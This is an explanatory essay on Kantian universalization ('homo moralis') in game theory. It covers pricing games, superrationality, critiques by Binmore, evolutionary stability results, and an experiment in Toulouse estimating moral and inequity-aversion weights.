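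In the main example, two firms sell similar products. If a firm charges *p* and its rival charges *q*, its profit is *p*(10 − *p* + *q*/2). When both firms choose best responses, each charges about 6.67 and makes a profit of 44.44. Now suppose one firm's owner universalizes price changes on the ordinary scale, imagining that the rival will match any percentage increase. She charges 8.57, but the rival raises its price only to 7.14, and her profit falls to 42.86.

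If she chooses the scale, she charges 7.14 and he charges 6.79. Her profit is 44.64, slightly more than if she had never universalized. This is also the most she could earn by committing to a price before he chose his. Sloev and Lianos check that she would not prefer any small common change on the new scale, but they do not check this for every large change.

Around these prices, her new scale has her suppose that he would respond to a 1% increase in her price by raising his by about 0.26%, rather than by 1% as before. That is exactly how much he would raise it as a best response, so she now chooses the price that a purely self-interested firm would choose if it could move first, even though she still describes her choice as a common change for both players.

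She can't do this when the firms choose quantities instead of prices. If she produces more, the rival's best response is to produce less, and no scale that gives larger actions larger numbers can make his cut count as matching her increase. On the ordinary scale she ends up producing nothing, because she expects him to match any cut she makes, but he produces more instead. A well-chosen scale can bring her profit as close as she likes to what each firm would earn if both were self-interested, but never above it. She could do better only if each player had a separate scale and his ran backward, but then the two would no longer be doing the same thing in any sense.

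## Is it a mistake to reason this way?

A player who reasons this way imagines the other player doing the same thing she does, however she defines "the same thing", even though he may not intend to do it. Critics say this confuses cause and effect. They can also point to choices that look inconsistent, and ask why a seller who knows she is the seller should care how she would fare as the buyer.

### Cooperating because the players are alike

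Some writers have argued that universalization is more than a moral motive, and that any rational player would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. LaVictoire et al. (2014) report that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued for this in the 1960s, and the philosopher Lawrence Davis later defended a similar view. The argument starts from the game's symmetry. Both players are rational, both know it, and both face the same payoffs, so whatever is rational for one is rational for the other. They will therefore either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each, so the rational choice must be to cooperate.

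The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the argument famous. Hofstadter (1985) calls players superrational if they see that the dilemma is symmetric, know that the others can see it too, and cooperate for that reason. Fourny (2017) describes a superrational player as considering only the diagonal of the payoff table, where both players make the same choice. Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty acquaintances, who would each get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Most defected, including the mathematics writer Martin Gardner, who did so with some regret.

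The symmetry shows at most that the players will choose alike, which they would also do if both defected. It doesn't let either player decide which choice they will both make. Suppose a player accepts the argument and is about to cooperate. She now expects the other player to cooperate too, in which case defecting would get her 3 instead of 2. She has a reason not to defect only if changing her mind would also change his.

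The game theorist Ken Binmore criticizes the argument bluntly in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007). He imagines an authoritative book on how rational people play games. If the book's advice were to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a reader who expected the other player to follow it would do better by defecting, so the book would be wrong about how rational people play.

Binmore also argues from what payoffs mean. Economists infer a person's payoffs from her choices. If they write 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with one, they mean that she would defect if she knew the other player had cooperated. If they write 1 for defecting against a defector and 0 for cooperating with one, they mean that she would also defect if she knew he had defected. She would defect either way, so she doesn't need to know which he has done. Binmore answers the complaint that this is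 a tautology by saying that nobody objects to 2 + 2 = 4 on that ground.

This refutes the symmetry argument but not homo moralis, because the payoffs in her formula are points or money, not everything she cares about. With κ = 0.6, she values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1.8 if she knows the other player has cooperated, and at 1.2 and 1 if she knows he has defected. She would cooperate in both cases, so by Binmore's definition she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the points alone would make it one.

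Symmetry isn't needed when one player's choice actually depends on the other's. LaVictoire and colleagues study computer programs that read each other's source code before playing a single prisoner's dilemma. A program can then cooperate on condition that the other will, and mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium even if the programs are quite different. But two people in separate rooms can't inspect each other this way.

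### Magical thinking

Some people seem to act as if their choices influenced other people's. *Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) describes a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. Some people played a prisoner's dilemma at the same time as their partners, while others moved second and knew what the first player had done. The second movers cooperated less often, even when the first player had cooperated. If people cooperated to repay kindness, learning that the first player had cooperated should have made them cooperate more. The result makes more sense if people feel that they can influence a choice that is still open but not one already made. Similarly, people in another experiment bet more on a coin that was about to be flipped than on one that had already landed out of sight.

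Daley and Sadowski model this as a belief that the other player will copy one's choice with some probability, which gives the same formula as homo moralis, with the probability in place of κ. The model fits behavior in several kinds of game. In the deer hunt, for example, it predicts that players will settle on deer only when that isn't too risky. But since the formulas are the same, this fit doesn't show whether people hold the false belief or have the moral motive.

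Shafir and Tversky's result is more informative because a fixed κ can't explain it. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, with a temptation payoff of 3, a homo moralis with κ above 1/2 cooperates whether or not she knows that the other player has already cooperated, but people in the experiment cooperated less when they knew. At least some of those who cooperated without knowing may have made the mistake that critics describe.

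Some philosophers deny that this reasoning is a mistake. Evidential decision theorists think a person should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Suppose two players are so similar that they choose alike 80% of the time, whichever action they take. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so an evidential reasoner cooperates, as she would whenever the chance of a match was above 75%. Causal decision theorists answer that her choice has no effect on the other player's, and that defecting gives her one more point whatever he does. The same dispute arises over Newcomb's paradox, in which someone chooses after a reliable predictor has acted on a forecast of her choice. Gardner compared Hofstadter's challenge to Newcomb's paradox.

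Homo moralis can cooperate whether or not her choice is evidence about the other player's. An evidential reasoner stops cooperating if she learns that the other player is nothing like her, but a homo moralis with κ = 0.6 continues. Salonia adds that a universalizing player's beliefs don't depend on what she does, and that she revises them in the usual way when she gets new evidence. One could test this by asking her to bet on the other player's choice. Unlike a universalizing player, a magical thinker would bet more on the other player's cooperation after deciding to cooperate herself.

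So homo moralis doesn't confuse cause and effect, but this defense doesn't show that every rational player should cooperate, as the symmetry argument was supposed to. The formula describes someone who cares about what would happen if both players did as she does. A player with κ = 0 doesn't care about this, but makes no error of logic. Kant thought a false promise was contrary to reason itself, but an economist who defends universalization as a preference can't claim that much.

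### Turning down an even chance

Even if her beliefs are sound, her preferences might not be. Salonia tests this with the earlier game of left, middle and right, in which two players each win a point if both go left, or if one goes to the middle and the other goes right. In the first case, a player thinks the other is equally likely to go left or to the middle. In the second, she thinks he is equally likely to go to the middle or right. The table shows her prospects, and her utility if κ = 0.6.

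| Her action | Chance of a point, first case | Chance of a point, second case | Payoff if both did this | Utility, first case | Utility, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Coin toss between middle and right | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

She goes left both times. In the first case she chooses an even chance of a point over nothing, and in the second she chooses nothing over an even chance of a point, so no ranking of material outcomes fits both choices. Salonia points out that selfish people, altruists and people who dislike inequality would never choose like this, because they all judge an action by what the players might actually get.

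Only a fairly strong universalizer makes this pair of choices. If κ is below 1/2, she prefers the coin toss to going left in the second case, and so keeps her even chance of a point.

Her choices seem erratic only if you ignore the fourth column. Going left gives an even chance of a point in one case and no chance in the other, but in both cases it is the best thing for the two players to do together. In an earlier version of the paper, Salonia calls a player consistent if she likes two actions equally whenever they have the same actual and imagined consequences. People who fear regret also care about things that don't happen. They compare what they get with what they would have got by choosing differently, while a universalizing player considers what she would have got if the *other* player had chosen differently.

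A critic could reply that any behavior looks consistent if one adds enough to the description of the outcomes. Salonia therefore works out which rules of consistent choice a universalizing player keeps. The player can still compare any two actions, and her ranking never goes in a circle. She partly gives up a rule called independence, which requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, she also likes a coin toss between A and C at least as much as one between B and C. Under this rule, a toss between two equally good actions should be exactly as good as either. In the second case, however, middle and right are worth 0.2 each and a toss between them is worth 0.5, because two players who both toss coins sometimes land on different actions and win the point.

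Salonia keeps independence only when a player universalizes the actions in the same way, meaning that she imagines the same action from the other player each time, or when nothing the other player does can affect the outcome. Salonia's main theorem is that a player follows these rules, together with three milder ones, if and only if she chooses as if she maximized a weighted average of her expected utility and her universalized utility.

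The second half of the theorem is enough to show that homo moralis is consistent. The first half is less certain in her case. In a symmetric game she imagines the other player doing exactly what she does, so she never universalizes two different actions in the same way, and the first form of independence never applies. A player who judged her actual prospects by the worst outcome instead of the average would then follow all the same rules, so the rules don't single out homo moralis.

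This defense also has a drawback, because points no longer measure how well things have gone for the player. Roemer describes his Kantian players as people with ordinary selfish preferences who optimize in an unusual way, so he can judge the results by their material payoffs. Salonia objects that economists have no grounds for saying two people have the same preferences if they choose differently in the same situation. A player who goes left in the second case would be worse off by her own standard if someone made her go to the middle, even though the middle would give her an even chance of a point.

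Salonia goes further and argues that no material compensation can make up for a player's loss of the action she prefers. This claim is too strong for homo moralis. If a seller with κ = 0.3 would rather keep the defective good, she will still sell it once her gain reaches three-tenths of the buyer's loss.

### A role she will never have

A seller can have true beliefs and consistent preferences and still wonder why the buyer's position should matter to her. In the second version of the sale, a rule against selling raises each player's average by 40 points, so she would have agreed to it before the coin assigned the roles. Now that the coin has made her the seller, she would gain 10 points by breaking the rule. Binmore makes the point with a man called Adam, who is supposed to bargain as if he might turn out to be Eve, even though he knows who he is and can't become her.

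Harsanyi and Rawls both assumed that people would keep to what they had agreed behind the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi attributed this to moral commitment, and Rawls to a natural duty to comply with just institutions. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, calls this "wishful thinking". If two people discuss a prisoner's dilemma behind the veil, they will probably agree to cooperate, but each will do better by defecting when they play. Binmore doubts that people have any inner mechanism that holds them to such agreements, and notes that nearly everyone who plays the game for money in a laboratory is defecting after about ten rounds.

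Binmore thinks veil agreements can still hold if somebody outside the agreement enforces them, or if people deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a cheat by withdrawing cooperation. The outside enforcer can be a court, or neighbors who mock or shun people who cheat. With repeated dealings, the two friends who couldn't agree on a concert or a film could take turns, for instance, and average 1.5 each.

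The sale works the same way if the players meet repeatedly and a coin toss assigns the roles each time. If one sale leads both players to sell from then on, the first to sell gains 10 points in that round but loses an average of 40 in every later round. Even with κ = 0, a seller keeps the good if each round matters to her at least a fifth as much as the one before. She will be the buyer about half the time, so she doesn't have to imagine being in that role.

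What people would agree on also depends on enforcement. Binmore finds that with reliable outside enforcement, they would adjust each person's payoffs to a common scale and choose the highest total, as Harsanyi thought. Without it, they would divide the gains from cooperation in fixed proportions, which is closer to Rawls. The economist Robert Sugden, in a comment printed with Binmore's lecture, explains that this second bargain is unusual because anyone who dislikes the role she ends up with may demand a new draw. An agreement that gave most of the gains to one role would not last, because whoever had the other role would keep asking for another draw.

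Binmore shows how a self-interested person can have good reason to honor a veil agreement, but this protects only people who can respond to a breach. If the same person were always the seller and the buyer never had a say, the buyer could not punish the seller, who would have no such reason to hold back. Binmore accepts this. He thinks fairness evolved to help people choose among ways of balancing power and can't replace power. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, points out that Binmore's bargain can have very unequal results, since the scale on which people compare their gains reflects their relative power. The people behind Rawls's veil, by contrast, are essentially alike, so it would be arbitrary to treat them unequally.

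A universalizing seller can make a similar moral reply. A coin toss made her the seller, so she did nothing to deserve the advantage. She knows which role she has, but that doesn't give her a better claim to the points than the buyer has. She can agree with everything Binmore says about incentives and still think it wrong to sell. This reply answers the charge that she has *no* reason to consider the buyer's position. It won't persuade someone who sees nothing wrong in profiting from luck, and it is weaker outside the laboratory, where a seller may have worked for years to get her position.

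### When the other player defects

Others can exploit a player who cooperates on moral grounds. For example, a defector exploits a homo moralis with κ above 1/2 when she cooperates with him even though she knows he will defect. She makes no mistake by her own standard, but many people would think she is foolish. Whether such people could survive among selfish ones is a separate question.

She is less exposed to defectors if her plan can depend on what the other player has done. Suppose the players move one after the other, in random order, and she plans to cooperate if she goes first and to copy the other player's move if she goes second. If both followed this plan, they would always cooperate and never have to respond to a defection, so her planned response to defection doesn't affect her universalized payoff. With any κ below 1, she prefers to defect against someone who has already defected,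 which gives her 1 instead of 0. A defector can take advantage of her only when she moves first or when both move at once.

In *Universalizing and the we* (2020), the philosopher Paul Studtmann and the economist Shyam Gouri Suresh object that a fixed κ treats morality as a trait, when a moral person should be able to choose whether to universalize. They add this choice to the prisoner's dilemma. A player who universalizes gets a psychic payoff equal to the points she would have had if the other player had done the same as her. The points she actually receives don't change.

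| Her choice | Psychic payoff if he cooperates | Psychic payoff if he defects |
|---|---|---|
| Universalize and cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Universalize and defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate without universalizing | 2 | 0 |
| Defect without universalizing | 3 | 1 |

Studtmann and Gouri Suresh liken the differences between a universalizer's payoffs and ordinary payoffs to moral emotions. A universalizer who defects against a cooperator values the result at 1 instead of 3, as if she felt guilty. If she cooperates with a defector, she values the result at 2 instead of 0, as if she had forgiven him.

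If she universalizes, she will cooperate, so her choice is between universalizing and cooperating, which is always worth 2 to her, and defecting without universalizing. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 2 when *p* is 1/2. So in one Nash equilibrium, each player universalizes and cooperates half the time and defects without universalizing the other half. They average 1.5 points each, more than the 1 they would get if both always defected.

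The game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one player universalizes and cooperates while the other defects. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh reject these because they think morality should demand the same of everyone. That requirement is reasonable, but it is itself a form of universalization, and it comes from outside the game. So they haven't derived morality from the players' pursuit of their own payoffs, even with psychic payoffs included.

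They also claim that a player who follows this rule gets a psychic payoff of 2 whatever the other player does. This is true only if she evaluates the rule as though he followed it too. Against someone who always defects, her psychic payoff in the table is 2 when she universalizes and 1 when she doesn't, so she averages 1.5. In actual points she averages 0.5, while the defector averages 2.

Feeling no loss when someone exploits her can also make her careless, because the size of the loss doesn't affect how often she cooperates. Suppose she lost 3 points, instead of getting nothing, when she cooperated with a defector. Two such players would still cooperate half the time but would average 0.75 points each, less than if both always defected.

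## Could players who reason this way survive among those who do not?

In Alger and Weibull's model of which goals could last in a population, homo moralis was the type hardest for rivals to displace. The model let people have almost any goal, including selfishness, altruism, a dislike of inequality and a fixed habit of always doing the same thing. The result may seem surprising, because a homo moralis with κ above 1/2 cooperates even with someone she knows will defect, so defectors look able to exploit a population of such people.

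### A rare type meets its own kind

In the model, members of a very large population meet in pairs to play a symmetric game. Each person has a type, which is whatever she tries to maximize, and nobody can see anyone else's type. Her type determines what she does, but types spread according to the payoffs their carriers earn in the game. Someone who values cooperating with defectors still earns nothing from it, so her type becomes rarer.

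Suppose nearly everyone has the same type, and a new type appears in a few people. Those with the common type, the residents, almost always meet other residents. If pairs formed by chance, carriers of the new type would also almost always meet residents. But people tend to meet others who resemble them. The model represents this tendency with the assortativity, σ, which is the probability that a carrier of a very rare type meets another carrier.

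Suppose the residents play *y*, so each earns π(*y*, *y*). A rare type that plays *x* then earns on average

(1 − σ) · π(*x*, *y*) + σ · π(*x*, *x*)

This is the homo moralis formula with σ in place of κ. If the residents are homo moralis with κ = σ, each already chooses an action that maximizes this expression, given what the others do. A rare type that acts differently can't earn more than the residents, and it earns less if the residents' action is the only one that maximizes the expression. If the residents choose an action that doesn't maximize it, a rare type that always takes an action with a higher value will spread.

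The second term describes a case that homo moralis only imagines but that actually occurs for a rare type, because a fraction σ of its carriers' partners act as they do. A player with the right κ does not need to know about σ.

### Cooperators among defectors

In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 2.5 while the cooperator gets 0. A rare cooperator in a population of defectors meets another cooperator with probability σ and so averages 2σ. The defectors get 1 from meeting each other, so cooperators can invade when σ exceeds 1/2. Once cooperators are common, they get 2 from meeting each other, while a rare defector averages 2.5(1 − σ) + σ. Cooperators therefore resist defectors when σ exceeds 1/3.

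| Assortativity σ | Rare cooperator among defectors, who earn 1 | Rare defector among cooperators, who earn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

These are the thresholds κ had in the same game. At σ = 0.4, whichever behavior is already common keeps the other out. If assortativity stays at 0.4 as the types' shares change, cooperators earn more than defectors only once they make up over two-thirds of the population, so a few moral people could not get cooperation started.

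A population can also be too moral to keep out defectors. At σ = 0.2, people with κ = 0.6 cooperate with each other and earn 2, but a rare defector earns 2.2 and spreads. People with κ = 0.2 defect and are safe from invasion, and so are purely selfish people, because they act the same way in this game. Only behavior affects payoffs, so selection favors neither of two types that always act alike.

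### Where assortativity comes from

Family is the simplest source. Suppose each child adopts the values of one parent, chosen by a separate coin toss for each child. If a girl has a very rare type, almost certainly only one of her parents has it. Her brother has an even chance of taking after that parent, so σ is 1/2 for siblings. For children who share only one parent, it is 1/4. The calculation is the same whether children inherit their values through genes or learn them at home, although human genetics is more complicated than a coin toss. The economist Theodore Bergstrom had already found in 1995 that the behavior that lasts between siblings is what people with κ = 1/2 would choose. He called it "semi-Kantian".

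The relatedness of siblings is exactly at the threshold where cooperators can invade. When cooperators are very rare, they average a payoff of 1, the same as defectors. But if they reach a tenth of the population, they average 1.1 and defectors only 1.075, so cooperation keeps spreading.

Unrelated people can also meet others who share their values more often than chance would suggest. Alger and Weibull describe business students who form partnerships after graduating. A teacher at one school changes what he teaches about ethics, and on average 40 students in a class of 100 adopt the new values. If a student who has adopted them picks a classmate as a partner, the chance of picking another who has is 39 in 99. If half of all partnerships are between classmates, σ is about 0.2. The students don't look for partners with the same ethics and couldn't recognize them, but they often choose people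 from their own class, where the new values spread.

The same person can therefore have a different κ in each part of her life. Family members share values more often than strangers in a market, so the model predicts she will be more moral at home than at work. It also predicts that paying people to do the right thing won't reduce their morality over time. Payment changes the payoffs, and so how homo moralis acts, but it doesn't change which κ lasts, because that depends only on who meets whom.

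### Either role may come up

The sale of the defective good always pairs a seller with a buyer, so Alger and Weibull also assume that everyone is equally likely to be in either role. A type's success is then the average over all its carriers, both sellers and buyers.

In the second version of the sale, the seller gains 10 points and the buyer loses 90. If everyone sells, the average is 155. A rare type that keeps the good has 200 as the seller. As the buyer, it has 190 if the seller is of the same type and 100 otherwise. Its average is

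½ · 200 + ½ · (100 + 90σ) = 150 + 45σ

The type that keeps the good averages more than 155 when σ exceeds 1/9, the same threshold as for κ. Between siblings, it averages 172.5 and spreads quickly. In the first version, where the seller gains 15 and the buyer loses 10, the type that sells does better at every σ.

The veil of ignorance comes from this averaging. A seller may know that she is the seller, but her type is still behind the veil, because other carriers of it are buyers at the same moment, and some of them face sellers of the same type. Laslier makes the point in terms of genes, noting that a man's genes include instructions for what he would have done as a woman.

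Laslier traces this idea to Selten, who noticed in 1980 that an equilibrium must meet stricter conditions when both roles belong to one species. One mutation could change how a person behaves both as a seller and as a buyer, whereas changing the behavior of both a bee and a flower would take separate mutations. In the labeled prisoner's dilemma at σ = 0.3, for example, a rare type that defects only as Left dies out among cooperators, but one that defects in both roles spreads.

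The argument fails if roles are inherited. If sellers' children always become sellers, a seller who keeps the good gives up 10 points every time. No carrier of her type is ever a buyer who benefits, so selling wins whatever σ is.

### What the theorem says

Alger and Weibull's theorem has two parts. First, homo moralis with κ = σ is stable against every type that acts differently, provided that it has only one best response to whatever the residents do in equilibrium. Second, any other type that settles on a single behavior is unstable if homo moralis with κ = σ would not settle on that behavior, provided that a type committed to any given behavior could appear.

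"Stable" here means that the residents earn more than the newcomers in *every* equilibrium the two types might reach, as long as the newcomers are rare enough. This definition doesn't cover how the residents became common or what would happen if newcomers arrived in large numbers.

Altruists can fail the "in every equilibrium" requirement. In the unlabeled prisoner's dilemma, two altruists with α = 0.3 can sustain cooperation, but if σ is also 0.3, a rare defector among them earns 2.05 to their 2 and spreads. The altruists are easier to invade because they cooperate, whereas Homo moralis with κ = 0.3 defects from the start.

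In other games the altruists have the advantage. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a counterexample to the first part of the theorem. Two people each choose how much effort to make, and the benefit to both depends more on the larger effort than on the smaller. With σ = ½, homo moralis residents choose an effort of 1.5 and earn 3.75 each. A rare type that tosses a coin to choose between 1.45 and 1.55 earns about 3.7512.

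The coin helps because two people who toss separately often make different efforts, and in this game a larger and a smaller effort together are worth more than two equal ones. Homo moralis misses this gain because she imagines the other player making the same effort she does. She would notice the gain if she imagined him tossing his own coin, as she does when she universalizes a probability of cooperating.

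Akdeniz and colleagues call this a relatively minor failure and repair the theorem by limiting which rare types can appear. They think the larger problem is that the theorem doesn't allow people to randomize in this way, or to settle into different roles without labels. They show that when people can do so, any stable type must behave like an ordinary altruist with α = σ. Homo moralis can then be unstable in games where it behaves differently from the altruist.

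The evidence from evolution therefore doesn't clearly favor universalization over altruism. In many games, including the sale and the shared beach, the two lead to the same behavior and do equally well. Where they differ, which one does better depends on the game and on which kinds of equilibrium people can reach.

### When people can see each other's types

The result depends on players being unable to see each other's types. Suppose a rare type can recognize its own members, cooperates with them and defects against everyone else. In a population of defectors, its members earn 1 against each resident, just as residents do against each other, but 2 when they meet one another. The type therefore spreads even if pairs form at random.

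Players can also benefit from having their goals recognized, because other people act differently in response. Many goals besides morality have this advantage. For example, if a firm's rivals know that its manager cares about sales as well as profit, they expect it to produce a lot and so produce less themselves. The firm can then end up with more profit than one whose manager cares only about profit.

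Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, recount a 2007 result by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya. When players are paired at random, only efficient outcomes survive if everyone can see each other's types, but self-interested behavior survives if nobody can, as the theorem predicts for σ = 0.

Real people are somewhere in between, and Akdeniz and colleagues doubt that the model's assumptions fit them. Humans are better than other animals at working out what others want, so their preferences should be less hidden. Members of human groups are not unusually closely related, and human morality extends to people who aren't relatives. If hidden preferences and assortative meetings were enough to produce morality, it should be found in many other species. Human culture may create kinds of assortativity that other animals lack, as with the business students,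 but this would have to be measured.

### When people choose their partners

Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, finds that the theorem no longer holds if who meets whom can also evolve. Behavior is then stable only if it is efficient and a Nash equilibrium in the payoffs. Mutual defection is vulnerable because a rare cooperator among defectors, who earns only 0.4 at σ = 0.2, would earn 2 if her type also met only its own members.

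Wang and Wu go further and let two people leave their current partners for each other whenever both would prefer to. Purely selfish people can do badly because they may be unable to sustain an efficient outcome. People who care only about the pair's total payoff sustain it easily, but others take advantage of them because they will accept a very small share.

If everyone can see each other's types, two other types do at least as well as any rival, however common or rare they are. The first wants the largest possible total payoff, and then as much of it as she can get for herself. In the prisoner's dilemma, she values mutual cooperation at 2 and every other outcome at 0. If she gets less than half of the largest total, she can leave with another dissatisfied player of her type, and they can toss a coin for the better role. The second type also cares about the total, but only when her partner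 is of her own type. She gets nothing from being matched with anyone else.

When types are hidden, only the second type still always does at least as well as its rivals. Someone of the first type may stay in a bad match because a new partner could turn out to be a stranger who behaves worse. Someone of the second type gets nothing from strangers anyway, so that risk doesn't deter her from leaving, and people of her type end up together.

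Neither type is a homo moralis. Both judge a pair of actions by the total payoff it produces, so they can accept that one partner goes through the door first while the other waits, whereas a homo moralis in a game without roles has to imagine both doing the same thing. But Wang and Wu assume that players lose nothing by finding a new partner, and their second type values her partner's type even when she can't observe it. The result therefore shows how strong a force partner choice could be, but is weaker evidence of its actual influence so far.

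### Neighbors are also rivals

The original model treats σ as given. *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2020) derives it from a model of people living on a great many islands, each with room for the same number of adults. Neighbors on an island play a game, and those who earn more have more children. Some children move to other islands, and all the children compete for the places of adults who have died.

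Because many children stay where they were born, a new type soon has several carriers on one island. Call the chance that a carrier's neighbor descends from the same first carrier *r*. But those neighbors also compete with her for places, and *λ* measures how much their success harms hers, relative to how much her own success helps her. With two adults on each island, and a game that has only a small effect on their lives, the goal that lasts is

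(1 − *λ*)(1 − *r*) · π(*x*, *y*) + (1 − *λ*)*r* · π(*x*, *x*) + *λ*(1 − *r*) · [π(*x*, *y*) − π(*y*, *x*)]

The first term is self-interest and the second is universalization. The third term, her lead over her neighbor, makes her envious or spiteful if *λ* is positive. If her neighbor's success helps her, *λ* is negative and she cares about him as an altruist would.

When actions are amounts, such as hours of work, the equilibrium conditions combine these motives into one net weight, which has the same role as κ but can be negative. With two adults on an island, the weight is (*r* − *λ*)/(1 − *λr*). The table lists some values for when half of all children move away, or look to other islands for someone to imitate.

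| How types spread | *r* | *λ* | Net weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes; all adults die after one period | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Genes; 80% of adults survive each period | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Genes; all adults die after one period, 40% risk of war | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| Imitation of successful adults | 0.14 | 0.33 | −0.20 |

In the first row, the benefit of living near one's own kind exactly cancels the harm of competing with them. People there universalize but are also envious, so two cottage owners with these motives would each clear the beach for three hours, just as selfish owners would. Biologists found a similar cancellation in the early 1990s.

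War changes this because an island whose members do well is more likely to win, and the losers die. A neighbor's success therefore partly helps the others on the island. People treat their neighbors better as war becomes more likely, and in this example *λ* becomes negative once the risk of war in each generation is above one in four.

In the last row, types spread when children copy the most successful adults. Neighbors compete to be copied by the same children, so each gains from making the other look less successful. The cottage owners would then work about 2.7 hours each, less than selfish people would. If more children took after their parents instead, the net weight would be closer to zero.

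### Explaining the motive is not justifying it

The theorem shows that moral players can survive among selfish ones, and it explains how a concern with what would happen if others did the same could spread without anyone intending it. A rich player who shares her wealth may feel that she is being fair, but Alger and Weibull argue that her motive survives because it insures the players who have it against turning out poor.

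This doesn't give any particular player a reason to have the motive. At σ = 0.6, rare cooperators average 1.2 points among defectors, but four in ten of them meet a defector and get nothing. Their type does well because the other cooperators do well, but a cooperator who gets nothing can't collect any of their points. If she cares only about her own payoff, the success of her type doesn't matter to her.

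If evolutionary success justified a goal, it would also justify some that few people would defend. Suppose the business students can recognize their classmates. In the model, they then have a κ of about 0.39 with each other and zero with everyone else. In the second version of the sale, such a student would keep the defective good rather than make a classmate lose 90 points, but would sell it to a stranger. Like Kant's wrongdoers, these students make an exception for themselves whenever they deal with people outside their class.

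## Do people choose differently when reminded that the roles could have been reversed?

A seller may dislike a plan she would not want others to follow and still sell the defective good because it doesn't occur to her that she could have been the buyer. If so, reminding her of this should make her more reluctant to sell. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested this in Toulouse in 2021 and 2022 with 453 participants, mostly economics students.

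### The same sale with and without a reminder

Each participant made forty choices, in two rounds of twenty. Both rounds used the same twenty sets of payoffs, in which the seller gained between 5 and 50 points from a sale and the buyer lost between 10 and 215. The buyer was a different anonymous participant each time, and each point was worth 2.5 euro cents.

In an unreminded round, the participant read only that she was the seller. In a reminded round, she read that she and her partner were equally likely to be the seller, that a random draw at the end would settle it, and that she should decide now what she would do in that role. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe consider the roles random in both rounds, since every participant had the same chance of either role in any given pair. In their view, the rounds differed only in whether the instructions included this fact.

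But the payment rules also differed. If the choice drawn for payment was made without the reminder, each person in the pair received points for their own choice as the seller and for the other person's choice, which they hadn't known about. If it was made with the reminder, only one person's choice counted.

The experiment also varied the wording. In the market wording, the participant chose between "Sell" and "Not Sell" and was told that the good had a defect. In the neutral wording, she chose between X and Y, with the same payoffs and no story. I call the selfish option "selling" in both. One group of 108 people played two rounds in the neutral wording, first without the reminder and then with it. Another group of 112 did the same in the market wording. The other 233 got the reminder in both rounds and played one round in each wording.

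| | Neutral wording | Market wording |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unreminded choices to sell | 44.3% | 58.4% |
| Fall with the reminder, same people | 15.3 points | 18.7 points |
| Fall with the reminder, different people | 7.3 points | 18.8 points |

The last row compares people whose first round had no reminder with people whose first round included one. The 7.3-point fall is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. The other three falls are much too large to attribute to chance. The reminder's effect doesn't differ significantly between the two wordings.

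In the sale where the seller gains 10 points and the buyer loses 90, the reminder lowered the share who sold from 46% to 32% with the market wording and from 42% to 29% with the neutral wording, among the same people. In the sale where the seller gains 15 points and the buyer loses 10, the share barely changed with the market wording, from 84% to 83%, but fell from 69% to 60% with the neutral wording.

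### Why self-interest predicts no change

Assigning the roles by coin toss halves a selfish seller's expected gain from selling but leaves it positive, so she should sell every time, with or without the reminder. A seller who cares about the buyer or dislikes ending up ahead (β) may choose not to sell, but the reminder shouldn't change her choice, because the coin toss halves the weight of these concerns along with her gain.

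Universalization adds κ times the buyer's loss to what the seller weighs against her gain, but only if she considers that she might have been the buyer. Suppose her β is 0.05 and her κ is 0.2. In the sale where she gains 10 points and the buyer loses 90, her lead grows by 100 points. She counts this as a loss of 5, so she sells if she doesn't consider the other role. The reminder adds 18 points to that loss, bringing it to 23, which is more than her gain, so she keeps the good.

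Some people switched the other way and sold only after the reminder. Switches in the predicted direction outnumbered these by 2.8 to 1 in the neutral wording and 4 to 1 in the market wording. The theory doesn't explain the opposite switches, but people making forty similar choices are likely to make some mistakes.

### Two motives and one ratio

To estimate κ and β, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat each group as one person who follows the formula but sometimes makes mistakes, especially when the two options are almost equally good. They then find the values of κ and β that best fit the group's choices.

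They report a κ of 0.223 with the neutral wording and 0.204 with the market wording, and a β of 0.203 and 0.106 respectively. Only the difference in β is statistically significant, so they conclude that the market wording makes people mind being ahead less but leaves their morality about the same.

These figures come only from people who switched at least once between the rounds, 98 of the 108 and 100 of the 112. The κ values for everyone are similar, at 0.223 and 0.196. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe also estimate κ for only those people who switched more often in the predicted direction than in the other. This raises κ to 0.441 in the neutral wording, but it selects people for showing the effect that κ is supposed to measure.

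A more serious problem is how the estimates separate κ from β. If a sale gains the seller *G* and costs the buyer *L*, a reminded seller sells if *G* − κ*L* ≥ β(*G* + *L*), which is the same as

*G*/*L* ≥ (β + κ)/(1 − β)

Her choices therefore depend on κ and β only through the ratio on the right. With the neutral estimates, that ratio is about 0.53, so she sells if she gains at least 53% of what the buyer loses. She would have the same cutoff with a κ of 0.53 and no dislike of being ahead, or with a β of 0.35 and a κ of zero. More reminded choices, or a wider range of payoffs, wouldn't tell these sellers apart.

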